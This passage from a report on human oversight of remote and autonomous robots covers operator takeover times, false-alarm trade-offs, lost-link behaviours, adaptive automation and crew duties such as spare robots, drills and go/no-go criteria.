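In an online drone study, Gundappa and colleagues allowed 17 seconds for a takeover, with 10 for the request and up to 7 for the person to react. Participants chose the right solution more often when a voice gave the reason for the request and the display highlighted the relevant sensor readings. Shortening a typical message from a 3.2-second sentence to 2.1 seconds of fragments, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", did not make people faster or more accurate.

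In their master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of a self-driving ground robot with a drone scouting ahead of it. When the robot asked for help, participants took an average of 3.6 seconds to decide whether to take over. That time covers only the decision. Participants had been watching the video all along, had practised with two requests and didn't have to drive a robot afterwards. They chose to take over in 31.8% of cases when the drone's information conflicted with the robot's, and in 7.6% when it didn't.

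*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) measured takeover. After a bolt-tightening tool failed, the operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to stop the robot and gain working control of it through a handle that transmits forces to the hand. The operator then finished the job manually in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the operator didn't realise that the robot had collided with itself, so an operator can have control of a robot without knowing what it is doing.

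None of these results includes the time it takes an operator to return from unrelated work. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on car drivers, found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had been doing something else, especially something mentally demanding. A remote operator would probably take longer still, since a driver can see the road directly.

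A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Gundappa and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which people with 5 seconds to take over reacted sooner than people with 7, but drove worse. In the CSIRO tunnel simulations, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* found that novices stepped in earlier than the other participants. The robot did not explore a significantly larger area with their help than it did alone, and some of their interventions made things worse. More experienced people waited longer to step in and helped more.

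The novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced participants' 6.8, while people with intermediate experience rated theirs at only 4.2. Just five of the 27 participants counted as experienced, and eight gave no usable confidence ratings, but the results are a reason not to treat confidence as evidence of skill. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

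Sometimes an operator can't rescue a failing robot by taking control. *RoboPSer* (2026) tested failures of a robot hand that spins a pen. Two operators, each with up to 30 minutes of practice, tried to recover the spin by taking control of all or part of the hand, and both failed in every case tested. Pen spinning is probably too fast for a person to correct. If a robot can fail faster than anyone can react, its designers have to prevent the failure or limit the damage.

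### False alarms and missed failures

A warning system has to decide how likely a failure must be before it sounds an alarm. If the only costs are those of a needless alarm and a missed failure, it should sound when:

chance of failure > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a false alarm wastes 20 seconds and a missed failure wastes an hour, the alarm should sound when the probability of failure exceeds 20 / 3,620, or about 0.6%. The threshold would be even lower for a robot carrying a casualty. But at such a low threshold, nearly all alarms may be false, and the operator will probably start to ignore them.

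Suppose a robot crosses 1,000 slopes, 20 of them dangerous, and its designers can choose between two settings:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous slopes that trigger an alarm | 19 | 14 |
| False alarms | 98 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 58% |
| True alarms the operator acts on in time | 60% | 90% |
| Failures prevented | 11.4 | 12.6 |

With these invented numbers, the strict setting prevents more failures even though it detects fewer. The sensitive setting would be better if operators acted in time on more than 66% of its true alarms. To find out whether they do, designers have to watch operators use the sensor for long enough to get tired of the false alarms, rather than test the sensor alone.

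Designers can ease the trade-off by giving a quiet early warning at a low threshold and a loud alarm at a higher one. Gundappa and colleagues describe a study in which drivers braked sooner when they heard a sound 20 seconds before the request to take over. They also cite a survey of professional pilots, which concluded that designers should minimise needless alerts and rank the rest. The Predator that crashed near Nogales, by contrast, used the same tone for every fault.

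Old information can also cause false alarms. Andersson and Othman note that a drone flying ahead may report an obstacle that has moved by the time the ground robot arrives. They suggest showing the operator how old the drone's information is. In their experiment, the drone's view conflicted with the robot's half the time, but only three participants said they would have preferred not to have it.

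An operator who is looking at another screen can still feel an alarm through the skin. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was coming from. In a simulator, participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with a display alone, and did not report a higher workload.

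They also rated it higher when they had the vest and the screens were off, which is a reason to treat these ratings with caution. The vest is more promising as an addition to the display than as a replacement.

### What a robot should do when its link drops

None of these warnings gets through if the robot has lost its link, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do. Each of the four main options can endanger people:

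| Behaviour | When it makes sense | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An arm is working inside a reactor, or people may be in the robot's path | A casualty is on board and enemy drones are searching the road |
| Return | The robot is empty and the way back is known to be clear | It would carry a casualty back towards the front, or lead an enemy to its crew |
| Continue | The rest of the route is short and simple, and help is waiting at the end | Something has changed that only the operator knows about, such as a collapsed bridge |
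| Seek a signal | The link worked a few metres back | The nearest good signal is on an exposed hilltop, or the battery is almost flat |

*Prompt2Auto* (2025) demonstrates the third option with a robot arm in a laboratory. When the arm detects that the link has failed or the delay has become too long, it finishes the movement it was making. That may be the safest choice for an arm halfway through setting down a container. But at the German chemical plant, a robot that kept turning the wrong valve after losing its link might have caused the explosion its crew was trying to prevent.

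The right setting changes during an evacuation. On the way out, an empty robot can reasonably turn back. Once the casualty is aboard, the robot should probably retreat a few metres to where the link last worked, wait briefly and then carry on towards the medics. If soldiers are walking beside it, they need a way to stop it by hand. The operator should set these rules for each part of the route before the robot leaves, and the screen should keep showing them after the link drops.

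The operator also needs to know how long the link has been down. A robot that keeps moving at 3 kilometres an hour could be 500 metres from its last confirmed position after ten minutes. Other people may need to know too. After a 2019 simulation of drones that had lost their links, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advised that air traffic controllers should get information about a lost link within two minutes.

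### Automation that responds to the operator

Adaptive automation takes over more of the work when the operator is struggling. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested it with 16 people. Each supervised a simulated drone and ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that had moved. Halfway through each five-minute mission, software could start identifying the drone's targets for them.

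In the manual condition, it never did. In the static condition, it always did. In the adaptive condition, it helped only people who had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. The results for the second half of the missions were:

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
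| Workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in awareness between static and adaptive automation. Both kinds of automation clearly helped.

The case for adapting is weaker than the table suggests. The software classed almost everyone as needing help, and switched on in all but four of the 64 adaptive missions. It did so at the same point as in the static condition, so people in both conditions had nearly identical help. Adapting to the individual can therefore hardly explain why people noticed 57.8% of the changes in the adaptive condition and 42.9% in the static one.

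Critics of adaptive automation object that an unexpected change of mode can itself reduce the operator's awareness. A robot that starts driving itself because its operator is overloaded does so when the operator is least likely to notice. The operator may then push the joystick, get no response and conclude that the link has failed. The 2009 experiment doesn't rule out this problem, because a spoken and written message announced the change, which happened at most once per mission and lasted until the mission ended.

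Letting the operator change the robot's level of autonomy avoids much of the surprise of an automatic switch. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes two experiments based on disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real one. Operators who could switch between levels of autonomy navigated better than those with a single mode. But an overloaded operator may not have time to switch. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to take on work automatically, with a clear announcement, but hand it back only when the operator accepts it.

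Newer research tries to detect trouble from the operator's body and voice. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used sensors including a chest-worn monitor, motion trackers, an eye tracker and a microphone on people supervising a simulated drone. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) aims to estimate awareness directly, without interrupting the operator.

These signals may be too slow for a takeover. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) draws on experiments that held each workload level constant for five minutes to give physiological signals time to respond, but the sliding robot had 30 seconds. The sensors seem better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to give an operator another robot. Even then, low workload is ambiguous, because a relaxed operator may either have everything under control or have stopped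 paying attention.

### Duties outside the interface

The operator could do everything right and still lose the sliding robot. The people who buy robots, train crews and authorise missions therefore owe operators more than a good display.

**Spare robots.** A spare helps only if the crew can get it to the start of the route in time. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* reports that lifting one of its robots into position took at least two people, so a spare may need extra crew. Ideally, the spare should use a different kind of radio link.

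If the fallback when a robot fails is for a person to walk to the bomb, that person needs to keep practising it. If the fallback is to drag a casualty off a stalled robot, the crew should time themselves doing it in the equipment they will wear, to check that they can finish in the time the casualty has.

Operators won't get enough practice with failures from real missions. If a robot fails once in 20 missions, in one of ten equally common ways, an operator who runs one mission a day will see each kind of failure about once every 200 days. Andersson and Othman cite driving studies in which people responded much faster after their first and second takeover requests, so even a little practice can help. But drills that always begin with a warning don't teach operators to notice silent failures, so some should come unannounced, while the operator is busy with something else.

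**Limits on robots per operator.** Commanders should base the limit on the worst few minutes of a mission. In the earlier example, the basic formula gave a maximum of four robots, but the 70% limit on busy time reduced it to two. If one robot is carrying a casualty over difficult ground, its operator should probably have no others. A second person could watch the other robots, or those robots could stop somewhere safe.

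**Criteria for not starting.** Someone should write these down before there is a casualty waiting. A crew might agree not to send a robot if:

- the operator already has the maximum number of robots
- nobody has tested the link along the route that day
- the crew has no fallback that would still work after the most likely failure
- in practice, the operator has needed more time to take over than the route's worst hazard allows

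Sometimes waiting will be even more dangerous for the casualty, so a named commander needs the authority to override the list. That commander should tell the operator which condition the mission fails to meet, because that is probably where the operator will have to take over.
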